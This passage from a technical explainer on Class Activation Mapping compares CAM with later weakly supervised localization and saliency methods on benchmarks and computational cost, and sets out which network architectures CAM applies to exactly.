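Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five later methods on all three datasets. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images, and CutMix replaces patches with pieces of other images. ACoL and ADL erase the brightest regions of the feature maps during training. SPG trains extra branches to separate objects from their background.

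| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| SPG | 62.2 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 63.6 |
| HaS | 62.6 | 68.9 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| ADL | 61.7 | 69.6 | 57.2 | 62.7 |
| ACoL | 61.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| Model trained on the few location labels | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

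None of the later methods beat CAM overall. This result doesn't depend much on how the maps are normalized. When they were divided by their maximum, CutMix beat CAM by only 0.2 points. HaS and ACoL spread the highlight over more of the object, but this rarely produced better boxes when each method used its best cut-off. Part of the earlier progress probably came from better classification, since top-1 localization scores depend on both classification and localization, and HaS and ACoL raised classification accuracy by more than 2 points.

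The model in the second-to-last row learned directly from the location labels that the other methods used only to choose settings. It located objects better than CAM with one labelled image per class on birds and OpenImages, and with three on ImageNet. The birds result is less surprising because one image for each of 200 species gives the model 200 pictures of birds. If the only goal is to find objects, a few location labels are therefore probably better used for training. However, the model produces a single mask of the foreground, whatever the class, so it can't replace CAM as an explanation of a classifier.

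The blob in the last row is a better baseline than the 5.5 percent chance level from 2015. It is drawn without using the image, yet it averages 50.5, only 14 points below CAM. On birds, CAM with randomly chosen settings had a MaxBoxAccV2 of 45.0 percent, lower than the blob's 54.4 percent.

CAM's training rarely failed, and its results varied less with the settings than those of most later methods, so Choe and colleagues recommended plain CAM to anyone with no location labels. It also located objects better than the gradient-based explanation methods they tried. On OpenImages it scored 60.5, compared with 57.5 for Integrated Gradients, the best of those methods, and 54.8 for ordinary pixel gradients.

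### Why image labels can't be enough

Researchers had gradually started using location labels for a reason. Choe and colleagues proved that class labels can be insufficient even for a perfect learner. Suppose that every patch of an image shows one recognizable thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. Suppose also that the learner knows the exact probability that an image is labelled "duck" if it contains a given kind of patch. The learner marks every patch for which this probability is at least $\tau$.

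For this to mark the whole duck and nothing else, $\tau$ must separate the parts of the duck from everything in the background. That is possible only if no background patch predicts "duck" better than some part of the duck does. For feet and water, the condition is

$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} \geq 1$$

In a hypothetical training set, 900 of the 1,000 patches of water are in duck pictures, as are 60 of the 100 patches of webbed feet, with the other 40 in goose pictures. The probability of "duck" is then 90 percent for a patch of water and 60 percent for a patch of webbed feet, so no cut-off can include the feet without also including the water.

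Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs that contain far more water than feet. Rarity alone isn't enough to cause it, however. If webbed feet appeared only in duck pictures, they would predict "duck" perfectly however rare they were. The trouble comes from the combination of a part that other classes share and a background that they don't. By Bayes' rule, the ratio above equals

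$$\frac{p(\text{feet} \mid \text{duck})}{p(\text{water} \mid \text{duck})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}$$

This suggests two remedies that change the data instead of the method. One is to collect more pictures of ducks with visible feet, and the other is to add pictures of water without ducks. In the example, adding 1,400 more patches of duckless water lowers the probability for water to 900 out of 2,400, or 37.5 percent, and a cut-off of 50 percent then separates the two correctly.

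The proof concerns methods that score a patch by how well it predicts the label. A method could do better by assuming, for example, that objects are compact or have clear edges. But those assumptions don't come from the class labels, which would be the same if the water were part of the duck.

### Why maps stop at the head

CAM more often covers too little of an object than too much. As with the briard, responding to the body helps a network little if it can already recognize the animal by its head. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) argues that the feature maps often contain the rest of the object but CAM fails to use it. The paper identifies three causes.

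The first is the pooling. In their example, one channel responds to a bird's head and another to its body. The two have similar peaks, 64.7 and 59.2, but the head is small, so its channel averages only 2.5 over the grid while the body's averages 9.9. Training compensates with a larger weight for the head:

| Channel | Peak | Average | Weight | Contribution to the score | Peak on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
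| Head | 64.7 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.100 | 2.6 |
| Body | 59.2 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.6 |

The two channels contribute almost equally to the score, but the head is more than four times as bright on the map because its contribution is concentrated in fewer cells. A cut-off at 20 percent of the maximum, or about 0.5, removes all but the brightest part of the body. The map still breaks down the score correctly, but the edge of the bright region doesn't mark the edge of the bird.

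Bae and colleagues replaced the ordinary average with one that counts only active cells, meaning those above a fraction $\theta$ of the channel's maximum:

$$F_k = \frac{\sum_{(x,y) \in A_k} f_k(x,y)}{|A_k|}, \qquad A_k = \{(x,y) : f_k(x,y) > \theta \max f_k\}$$

A small but strong response then no longer needs a large weight. However, each channel now has its own divisor, which changes from image to image, so the average of the usual map no longer equals the class score.

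The second cause is negative weights. A channel with a negative weight for a class should ideally be active only away from the object, but classes share parts. A channel that responds to the bodies of cats may also respond to the body of a dog, where its negative weight for "dog" lowers the map's values. Bae and colleagues found that channels with negative weights overlapped with the true boxes about as often as channels with positive ones. To fix this, they set the negative weights to zero when computing the map.

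The third problem is the cut-off, which depends on the highest value. When many channels peak at the same spot, that value becomes extreme and the box shrinks, as with the dog's head at the start of this section. Bae and colleagues instead set the cut-off at 35 percent of the 90th percentile, which a few extreme points can't change much.

With VGG-16 and the true class given, accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 changed as follows:

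| Change to CAM | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.68% | 59.65% |
| Pooling over active cells only | 64.10% | 62.38% |
| Negative weights set to zero | 64.30% | 60.44% |
| Cut-off based on the 90th percentile | 65.90% | 62.08% |
| All three | 80.72% | 62.68% |

The 27-point gain on birds probably overstates the improvement in the maps. Choe and colleagues reached 71.1 percent on the same birds with plain CAM on VGG-16, using the best cut-off. On OpenImages, where the measure doesn't depend on a cut-off, the three changes together added 1.5 to 2.9 points. Bae and colleagues suggested that birds benefit more because the species share feathers and wings, so only small regions tell them apart.

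Bae and colleagues also made the comparison missing from Oh and Noh's experiments by removing the negative weights from an ordinary softmax head. On VGG-16, this raised top-1 localization on ImageNet from 41.91 to 42.39 percent, slightly more than CAM had gained from the sigmoid head on the same type of network.

Some maps cover too much of the image rather than too little. Researchers often make the grid finer by reducing the stride, the distance a kernel moves between positions. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) observed in *MinMaxCAM* that CAM on ResNet and MobileNet networks with a reduced stride could highlight large parts of the background, and sometimes the whole image. To correct this, they masked each image by multiplying it by its map, and added two penalties to training. The first penalises differences between the features of masked images of the same class, which shrinks the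 map towards what those images have in common. The second penalises differences between the features of the masked image and the full one, which stops the map from shrinking too far.

Both penalties adjust only the linear head. Under Choe and colleagues' protocol, localization accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points on ImageNet and by 4.8 to 12.8 points on birds, depending on the network. This is better evidence of progress than most earlier results because the settings were chosen using separate validation images.

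### Newer networks

The choice of network can affect localization more than any of these corrections. Yasuki and Taki applied plain CAM to RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels of up to 31 by 31 cells, and located 90.99 percent of the birds at an IoU threshold of 0.5. CAM on the older ResNet located 73.2 percent.

Yasuki and Taki attributed RepLKNet's better localization to better feature maps. Many of its channels covered the whole bird, and its channels with negative weights were mostly inactive, which largely avoids the second problem that Bae and colleagues had described. The evidence didn't fit the explanation that larger kernels help by letting each cell take in more of the picture. SLaK, a network with even larger kernels, still produced small highlights, and among the RepLKNet models the better localizers tended to have smaller effective receptive fields.

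The 90.99 percent score comes from the best of several saved versions of one model, and twelve other RepLKNet models scored between 56 and 87 percent. Models pre-trained on more data tended to do worse. There is little sign of a similar jump on ImageNet, where maps built only from RepLKNet's positively weighted channels scored 60.1 percent, even though Yasuki and Taki chose the cut-off on the test images.

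Yasuki and Taki got an even higher score by discarding the class weights. They used the first principal component of the feature maps, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in them, as the map. It located 93.6 percent of the birds. This map is the same for every class, so it doesn't explain why the network chose one species over another.

*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) addresses CAM's coarse outlines by using several layers of the network. It adds up the positive gradients of the class score at different layers, groups cells with similar features into regions, and gives each cell its region's average value. Because early layers have finer grids, the regions follow the edges of objects more closely than CAM's blobs do.

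Cai and Abhayaratne mainly tested segmentation, in which the map has to assign a class to each pixel. They measured mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and true pixels averaged over the classes. On the Pascal VOC training images, Region-CAM scored 60.12 percent and CAM 46.51 percent. On MS COCO, which has more cluttered scenes, they scored 36.38 and 20.15 percent. These figures use the best cut-off for each method, but Region-CAM also scored higher on average over all cut-offs (38.39 against 26.78 percent on Pascal VOC).

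In predicting bounding boxes on ImageNet with VGG-16, Region-CAM reached a top-1 localization accuracy of 51.7 percent, compared with 43.6 percent for Grad-CAM. Without averaging over regions, its accuracy was 43.1 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from grouping similar cells. Grouping is reasonable for finding objects, but a cell can then be highlighted because it resembles its neighbours, whether or not it raised the class score.

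The highest scores of 2026 come from *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026), which separates the two tasks completely. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and leaves it unchanged. A small added module learns to divide each image into foreground, background and an ambiguous remainder, so that the foreground's features identify the right class and the background's do not. Given the true class, TriLite located 77.9 percent of objects on ImageNet and 98.5 percent of birds.

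Sabaghi and Oramas list CAM on VGG-16 at 59.0 percent on ImageNet and 55.1 percent on birds. The bird figure is a weak baseline, since CAM reached 71.1 percent on birds with a better cut-off and 90.99 percent with a better network. TriLite's improvement on ImageNet is more convincing, because Choe and colleagues' best result for CAM at the same overlap was 65.3 percent. Part of that improvement comes from the pre-training, as the same module scored 71.7 percent on a transformer trained with ImageNet's class labels. This fits the proof about ducks and water, because the extra knowledge of what belongs together comes from outside the class labels. However, TriLite predicts the class with a separate layer, so its map doesn't explain that prediction.

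*Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) describes CAM and its relatives as still the most widely used mechanism for weak localization, but lists partial coverage and coarse resolution among their faults. Some researchers now include location labels in training, as Choe and colleagues had suggested. In an experiment in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026), Grad-CAM maps had a MaxBoxAccV2 of 58.8 percent when training used no boxes. Boxes for 400 training images raised this to 63.1 percent, and boxes for 4,000 raised it to 66.3 percent.

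## What is saved by needing no backward pass?

CAM needs almost no computation beyond classifying the image. Many methods that locate objects better than CAM need extra computation, either during training or for every image.

During a forward pass, which computes the scores layer by layer, software can delete a layer's activations as soon as no later layer needs them.

A backward pass runs in the opposite direction, starting from one number, such as the dog score. It uses the chain rule to work out, layer by layer, how much that number would change if each activation changed slightly. These rates of change are the gradients. For a convolutional layer, carrying the gradient from the outputs back to the inputs takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass, because the same weights link the same positions. A backward pass all the way to the pixels therefore roughly doubles the arithmetic.

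A backward pass also takes memory. Most networks contain ReLU steps, which set negative activations to zero, and the gradient passes through them only where the activation was positive. Software must therefore keep information from the forward pass until the backward pass has used it.

CAM skips all of this. ResNet-50, a common GAP-linear network, ends with 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026, *One Size Doesn't Fit All*). The map for one class takes one multiplication per channel in each grid cell, or 2,048 × 49 = 100,352. For a 224 by 224 image, the first of the network's dozens of layers applies 64 kernels of 7 × 7 × 3 weights at 112 × 112 positions. That takes about 118 million multiplications, more than a thousand times as many as the map.

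### Why Grad-CAM gives the same map

Grad-CAM replaces the weights of the linear head with averaged gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues compute one weight per channel and then add up the weighted feature maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad G_c(x,y) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Grad-CAM sets negative values in its maps to zero to show only what supports the class. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen class and located objects less well.

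Grad-CAM needs only a partial backward pass, from the score to the layer whose feature maps the user has chosen. In the standard VGG-16, the gradient passes through three fully connected layers and a pooling step to reach the last convolutional layer, and it doesn't need to be computed for the earlier convolutional layers. *FAME* (2026) attributes Grad-CAM's speed in a face recognition test to this short path. Grad-CAM was the fastest method tested, taking 366 seconds for 700 pairs of photographs, or about half a second per pair, on the IResNet101 network.

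On a GAP-linear network, even the partial backward pass is unnecessary. Apart from the bias, the class score is a weighted sum in which each activation $f_k(x,y)$ appears exactly once, multiplied by $w_k^c/N$. Its gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)} = \frac{w_k^c}{N}$$

This is the same at every cell and for every image, so anyone can read it from the weights. Averaging $N$ equal values changes nothing, which means that $\alpha_k^c$ is also $w_k^c/N$ and

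$$G_c(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\max\big(0, M_c(x,y)\big)$$

Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is CAM divided by the number of cells, with negative values set to zero. Draelos and Carin proved this for both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell. The two methods give the same map when all cells within each channel have the same gradient.

In the worked example, the cat weights were 2 and 0.5 and the grid had four cells, so the gradients are 0.5 and 0.125. The Grad-CAM map for "cat" is 2 in the top left cell and 0.25 in both bottom cells, a quarter of the CAM values of 8 and 1. For "dog", the bottom cells get 1.5 instead of 6, and the top left cell gets 0 instead of −4. Dividing by the maximum removes the factor of four, but the Grad-CAM map still doesn't show that the top left cell counted against "dog".

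The proof requires the gradient of the score. Some methods, including the one Sahar and colleagues propose, start from the probability after softmax, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. With two classes, cat and dog, applying Grad-CAM to the cat probability would give a map proportional to the cat map minus the dog map, before negative values are removed. On a GAP-linear network, software could also compute this map from the weights and probabilities, without a backward pass.

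*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that CAM can itself count as a gradient-based method, because its weights are effectively gradients. Unlike other gradient-based methods, CAM doesn't need a backward pass to find them.

### Measured times

The multiplications saved over Grad-CAM on a GAP-linear network are trivial, but measured times can still differ. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, timed five methods on a classifier that looks for prostate cancer in small tiles cut from images of tissue slides. The classifier consists of VGG-16's convolutional layers, global max pooling and one fully connected layer. CAM's map doesn't add up to the score when the pooling takes a maximum, but the work needed to compute it is the same. The tests ran on an Nvidia A40 graphics card, with a slide of 1,499 tiles:

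| Method | Time per tile | Time per slide | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 s | 0.99 min | 1,084 MB |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.08 s | 2.19 min | 1,578 MB |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s | 2.20 min | 1,578 MB |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.11 s | 2.98 min | 2,476 MB |
| Occlusion | 1.06 s | 26.87 min | 36,308 MB |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that emphasizes positive gradients. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the network's confidence changes, so it needs a new forward pass for each part.

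Krebs and colleagues found that CAM took half as long as its two gradient-based variants. The gradient only had to pass through one fully connected layer and a pooling step, which is too little arithmetic to explain the difference. They used a different software library for CAM, so some of the difference probably comes from the software. For example, a program may compute gradients for earlier layers even though the map doesn't use them. CAM's time also varied, with a spread as large as its average.

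The saving didn't decide which method Krebs and colleagues used either. They chose HiResCAM, partly because its maps agreed better with occlusion maps, which pathologists had found meaningful in earlier work. Their own implementation of HiResCAM cut the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. When a method already takes a fraction of a second, doubling its speed matters less than the quality of its maps.

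### Methods that run the network many times

The large differences in cost are between CAM or Grad-CAM and the methods that avoid gradients by running the network repeatedly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, use the feature maps themselves as masks:

1. Run the network once and take the feature maps of a chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and scale it to values between 0 and 1.
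3. Multiply the image by each of these masks and run the network on every masked copy.
4. Compare each class score with the score for a baseline image, and turn the differences into channel weights with softmax.
5. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero.

Score-CAM takes about one forward pass per channel, or 2,048 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues considered this worthwhile because gradients can be noisy or vanish. In one of their examples, the channel with the largest gradient weight raised the score least when the input was limited to the region that the channel highlighted. However, the gradient at the last convolutional layer of a GAP-linear network is always $w_k^c/N$, so it can't vanish unless the weight itself is zero.

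In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) timed the methods on ResNet-50 with an Nvidia 1080 Ti. An ImageNet photograph took 0.028 seconds with Grad-CAM and 4.036 seconds with Score-CAM, 144 times as long. The ratio is well below 2,048, probably because a graphics card can process many masked copies together. Group-CAM, which needs fewer masks because it combines similar channels into groups, took 0.498 seconds. At these speeds, 100,000 photographs would take 47 minutes with Grad-CAM, 14 hours with Group-CAM and almost five days with Score-CAM.

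For its extra running time, Score-CAM does better than Grad-CAM on one measure and worse on another. Two comparisons from 2026 used ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's confidence fell when the map was used to mask the image. The average fall was 20.1 percent with Score-CAM and 26.3 percent with Grad-CAM in the tests by Dekdegue and colleagues, and 48.9 and 54.1 percent in those by Sahar and colleagues. But Score-CAM did worse on the deletion test, where a lower area under the curve is better, scoring 0.211 against Grad-CAM's 0.182 in the first paper and 0.116 against 0.093 in the second. The confidence measure also favours Score-CAM because it resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights.

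*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) instead removes one channel at a time by setting its feature map to zero, and bases the channel's weight on how far the class score falls. This also takes one run per channel, but only the layers after the chosen one have to run again, because the image and the earlier layers' outputs stay the same. The running time therefore depends heavily on the layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that feature ablation, a general method of removing features, took 232 seconds per image on ResNet-18 and 192 seconds on VGG-16 for maps at the first layer, where nearly the whole network has to run again.

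Recipro-CAM needs much less computation because it tests grid cells instead of channels. Byun and Lee proposed it in *ReciproCAM* (2024) for cases where gradients are unavailable and other methods are too slow. The procedure keeps the activations at one cell, removes the rest, and runs only the later layers (also described in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, 2023). The resulting score becomes that cell's value on the map. A 7 by 7 grid takes 49 short runs, whatever the number of channels. Eshghi and colleagues list it as 148 times faster than Score-CAM. If that ratio held on the hardware Dekdegue and colleagues used, Recipro-CAM would take about as long as Grad-CAM.

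On a GAP-linear network, the results of the last two methods can be calculated from the weights and feature maps without repeated runs. Removing channel $k$ from the last layer lowers the class score by exactly $w_k^c F_k$. In the worked example, removing the first channel lowers the cat score from 2.5 to 0.5, a drop equal to the channel's weight of 2 times its average of 1. Keeping only one cell gives a score of $M_c(x,y)/N + b_c$, which is CAM's value for that cell, scaled and shifted by constants. For "cat", the four runs would produce 2, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, each a quarter of the value in the original map. The repeated runs are useful on other networks, where no fixed weight connects a channel to a class.

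### Where the advantage is real

CAM needs no gradients, which matters most when none are available. Software for running finished models may support only the forward pass, and Eshghi and colleagues recommend gradient-free methods for models already in use. A developer can build CAM into a GAP-linear network before releasing it, so that the model outputs its scores and maps together. This is possible because the map is just the linear head applied at every cell.

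CAM requires access to the inside of the model. A hospital that buys a closed product that returns only a probability can't compute CAM, Score-CAM or Recipro-CAM. Occlusion still works, since it needs only inputs and outputs. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, recognize this advantage for vendors' models but point out that some methods of this kind need thousands of forward passes per slide. Covering tissue with a solid colour also creates images unlike any real tissue, which can distort the result.

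Limited memory is another reason to prefer CAM, mainly over methods that run a backward pass through the whole network. In the prostate cancer test, layer-wise relevance propagation used more than twice as much memory as CAM, which Krebs and colleagues attributed to a procedure equivalent to a complete backward pass. Grad-CAM should need little more memory than CAM, because its partial backward pass requires nothing from the layers before the chosen one. The 494 MB difference between CAM and related gradient-based methods may again reflect the software. Occlusion has no backward pass, yet it used the most memory, probably because the program processed many covered copies of a tile at once.

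The saving grows when a user wants maps for every class. On ResNet-50, CAM needs about 100 million multiplications to map all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is fewer than the network's first layer uses. Grad-CAM normally needs a separate backward pass for each class. If software repeated the entire procedure for each one, 1,000 maps at 0.028 seconds each would take 28 seconds. Score-CAM could be faster than Grad-CAM here, because its masks are the same for every class and each masked run returns all 1,000 scores. Its four seconds of masked runs could supply the weights for all the maps.

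CAM is also convenient when the maps form part of training. SEAM, a segmentation method that Eshghi and colleagues describe, trains a network so that transforming the image transforms its maps in the same way. The training loss then depends on the map, so software has to compute how each weight affects the loss through the map. This is straightforward for CAM, which only multiplies and adds activations and weights. With a map made from gradients, the software may have to differentiate those gradients again, which takes another backward pass. Grad-CAM avoids this on a GAP-linear network if the program reads the gradients from the weights, but then it is computing CAM. Score-CAM would be impractical because each training image would need thousands of runs of the network every time it was used.

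All these demands recur with every map, whereas a network that doesn't suit CAM needs retraining only once. Oh and Noh's ResNet-50 took 58.2 hours to train without their extra head. Suppose retraining another network took just as long and CAM then saved 0.04 seconds per map, as it did over HiResCAM in the prostate cancer test. The user would need to make more than 5 million maps to recover the time. Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to retrain a network that Grad-CAM can already explain. If the alternative were Score-CAM at four seconds per map, about 52,000 maps would be enough.

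## Which networks does it work on, and when must one be retrained?

Many common networks suit CAM without retraining. Whether a network does depends only on how it computes class scores from its last feature maps. CAM is exact on any GAP-linear network, whose class scores are fixed weighted sums of the channel averages $F_k$, plus a bias. The steps before the averaging can be of any number and kind, including nonlinear steps and attention, because CAM starts from whatever grids the network averages. Every step after the averaging must be linear.

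### What breaks the decomposition

A second fully connected layer doesn't cause a problem by itself. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, whose weights come from multiplying the two weight matrices:

$$V(UF + a) + b = (VU)F + (Va + b)$$

If there were nothing nonlinear between the two layers, CAM could use the weights in $VU$. But two layers could then do no more than one, so designers put a nonlinear step such as a ReLU between them, which makes CAM's decomposition invalid.

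In the worked example with the cat and the dog, both channels averaged 1. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\max(0, F_1 - F_2)$. The result is 0 when we use the channel averages. If we apply the same formula to each cell, we get 4 in the top left and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 1. The map would show evidence in the top left that had no effect on the score, because the second channel's activity at the bottom of the picture cancelled it out.

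Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, trained two versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one with a linear head and one with a head of three linear layers with nonlinear steps between them. They classified 70.5 and 71.4 percent of images correctly. Karjauv then applied each head to every grid cell. The correct class scored highest in 52.8 percent of the cells covering the object with the linear head, but in only 16.3 percent with the three-layer head. The same change of head lowered a small vision transformer's score only from 49.7 to 47.4 percent, possibly because attention had already spread information about the whole image to every cell.

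Layer normalization after pooling is a milder problem. It subtracts the mean of the pooled values from each value and divides by their standard deviation, which changes from image to image. Suppose an image has two cells with channel values of (4, 0) and (0, 2). The channel averages are 2 and 1, which layer normalization turns into 1 and −1. With the cat weights of 2 and 0.5, the score is 1.5. Normalizing each cell separately gives cell scores of 1.5 and −1.5, which average to 0 rather than 1.5.

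There is a way to repair this without retraining. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the pooled values and $m(x,y)$ is the mean over all channels at one cell, then the map

$$M_c(x,y) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k w_k^c \big(f_k(x,y) - m(x,y)\big)$$

averages to the score, apart from the bias. (Layer normalization usually also has a learned scale and shift, but these are linear and can be merged into the head.) In the example, the two cells get 6 and −3, which average to 1.5 as they should. However, $\sigma$ depends on every cell, so a change in one part of the image also changes the contributions of the rest.

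Once a network is trained, batch normalization doesn't have this problem. It uses a stored mean and variance that are the same for every image, so it is another linear step.

CAM also doesn't suit some networks that are linear after their last feature maps. If a network skips the averaging and feeds every cell of every channel into one fully connected layer, each channel has a separate weight for each cell, but CAM needs one weight per channel. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM breaks the score down exactly for these networks.

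### Which networks qualify

Draelos and Carin name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks that CAM works on without modification. For newer designs, checking the code is safer than relying on a description such as "uses global average pooling", which doesn't specify what follows the pooling.

| Network | Steps after the last feature maps | Use of CAM |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ResNet, DenseNet | Average, linear head | Exact as built |
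| Swin | Average, linear head | Exact as built |
| ConvNeXt | Average, layer normalization, linear head | Exact only with the correction above |
| MaxViT | Average, several linear layers and a nonlinear step | Approximate |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | Attention pooling | Approximate |
| Vision transformer with a class token | Classifier reads a separate token | Approximate |
| AlexNet, VGG | Several fully connected layers with nonlinear steps | Needs altering and retraining |

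Swin is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The tokens form a grid, so each position in the list can serve as a channel with its own feature map. The version of Swin in Towhee, an open-source software library, normalizes the tokens, averages them, and then applies a linear head. This normalization does not interfere with CAM, which can start from the normalized tokens.

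ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, has the same steps in a different order, with layer normalization between the average pooling and the linear layer (PyTorch, *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext*). Yasuki and Taki still applied CAM to it and found that the maps tended to cover large areas. They linked this to the architecture because ConvNeXt's pooled values were spread widely around zero even before training.

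MaxViT combines convolutions with attention. JAX AI Stack's *Porting a PyTorch model to JAX* describes MaxViT's classifier as average pooling followed by a few linear layers and a Tanh, a nonlinear function that maps values to between −1 and 1. Both descriptions are of torchvision's implementations, and other libraries may build networks of the same name differently.

Many transformers classify an image using only a class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches through attention, instead of averaging the patches. The final patch tokens then have no direct effect on the score. A user can still apply the classifier to them, but the results won't add up to the network's prediction. Attention pooling, which CLIP's ResNet-50 uses, replaces the plain average with a weighted one whose weights depend on the image, so a plain CAM map leaves out part of the calculation.

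Some networks don't need a linear head. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) removed it and used the pooled averages directly as class scores, as Network in Network had done. The last feature maps then serve as the class maps, but the network needs at least one channel per class. ResNet-50 has enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but ResNet-18 has only 512 channels.

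A developer can build the maps into an ordinary GAP-linear network by copying the head's weights into a 1×1 convolution and moving the averaging to the end. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) proves that this leaves the class scores unchanged, so no training is necessary.

### Results from unmodified classifiers

Karjauv tested this on five already trained ImageNet classifiers without changing or retraining them. Each produces a 7 by 7 grid from a 224 by 224 pixel image. Karjauv applied the head to every cell and recorded which of the 1,000 classes scored highest there, instead of choosing one class and drawing its map. The softmax shift doesn't affect this result, because it raises or lowers the scores of all the classes in a cell by the same amount.

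Karjauv counted a cell as part of the object if any of it overlapped one of ImageNet's boxes, and as background otherwise. All values are percentages:

| Network | Images classified correctly | Images with the right class in at least one object cell | Object cells with the right class | Images with the right class in at least one background cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 55.3 |
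| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| MaxViT-B | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 |

In more than 90 percent of images, every network gave the right class the highest score in at least one object cell. In some of these images, the network's overall answer was wrong. A small object can produce strong evidence in a few cells, and the average then dilutes that evidence.

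But this measure of detection is very lenient. The network makes one prediction for each cell the object covers, and the object counts as detected if any of them is correct. A map that repeated the network's overall answer in all 49 cells would contain no information about location, yet it would still score about 78 to 85 percent, the same as the network's ordinary accuracy. The actual results are only 10 to 15 points higher.

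The share of object cells with the right class is more informative than the detection rate, and it varies much more. ResNet-50 detected the class in 94.3 percent of images but got only a third of its object cells right. In ResNet-18, the three-layer head cut the share of correct object cells by more than two thirds, but detection fell only from 87.3 to 83.4 percent. The share is imprecise, though, because the boxes around objects include some background.

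The results for Swin and MaxViT are harder to interpret. These networks got most of their object cells right, but in about 90 percent of images they also assigned the right class to background cells. Attention exchanges information between distant patches, so a cell's score may reflect objects elsewhere in the picture.

Karjauv took the classifiers from the timm library and described all five as averaging their last grids. If timm builds ConvNeXt and MaxViT as torchvision does, their cell scores don't average exactly to the class scores. The detection rates would still be valid measurements of those cell scores, but the maps would not exactly explain the networks' predictions. The same applies to ViT-B/16, a class-token transformer. It had the right class in 72.7 percent of object cells and in at least one object cell in 90.8 percent of images, so its patch tokens contain useful evidence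 about location even though the classifier doesn't take them as input.

On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, ResNet-50 classified 7.2 percent of images correctly but predicted the right class in at least one cell for 38.9 percent. This test was even more lenient because ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so a correct prediction anywhere in the image counted.

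A better demonstration used artificial pictures of three to five geometric symbols. Karjauv labeled each picture with only one of its symbols, chosen at random. Even a perfect network could match that label only about 26 percent of the time, and ResNet-18 did about that well. When Karjauv applied the network's head to each cell separately, it correctly classified 94 percent of the cells covering a symbol. Average pooling had therefore allowed the network to learn from incomplete labels which symbol was where. A small transformer reached 63 percent, though it might have done better with more careful training. Plain symbols are much easier to separate than the contents of a photograph.

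### Altering and retraining a network

AlexNet and VGG have no weights that connect each channel directly to a class, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild the end of these networks:

1. They removed the layers after a chosen convolutional layer. In VGG this was the last one, and they discarded the pooling step after it as well as the fully connected layers.
2. They added a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 kernels and 1,024 channels.
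3. They added global average pooling and a linear layer with softmax for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
4. They fine-tuned the resulting network on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network from its existing weights. It was necessary because the new layers had no useful weights to start with. Training the whole network from scratch gave similar results.

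In VGG-16, the change replaces three fully connected layers that have about 124 million weights with a convolution and a linear layer that together have fewer than 6 million. The altered networks usually classified images slightly less accurately than the originals.

GoogLeNet already met the condition, but Zhou and colleagues also altered it, cutting the network at an earlier layer to get a finer 14 by 14 grid. Anyone satisfied with the coarser map could have used the original weights without retraining. The altered VGG also had a 14 by 14 grid, and AlexNet had a 13 by 13 grid.

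Retraining also changes what the map explains. Suppose a hospital uses a VGG classifier and wants to know why it misread a particular scan. If engineers replace its last layers and retrain it, CAM will explain the new network, which may have learned different features and may even classify the scan correctly. Altering a network therefore makes sense when its owner intends to use the altered version, but it is a poor way to investigate a decision the original has already made.

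### Training only a linear head

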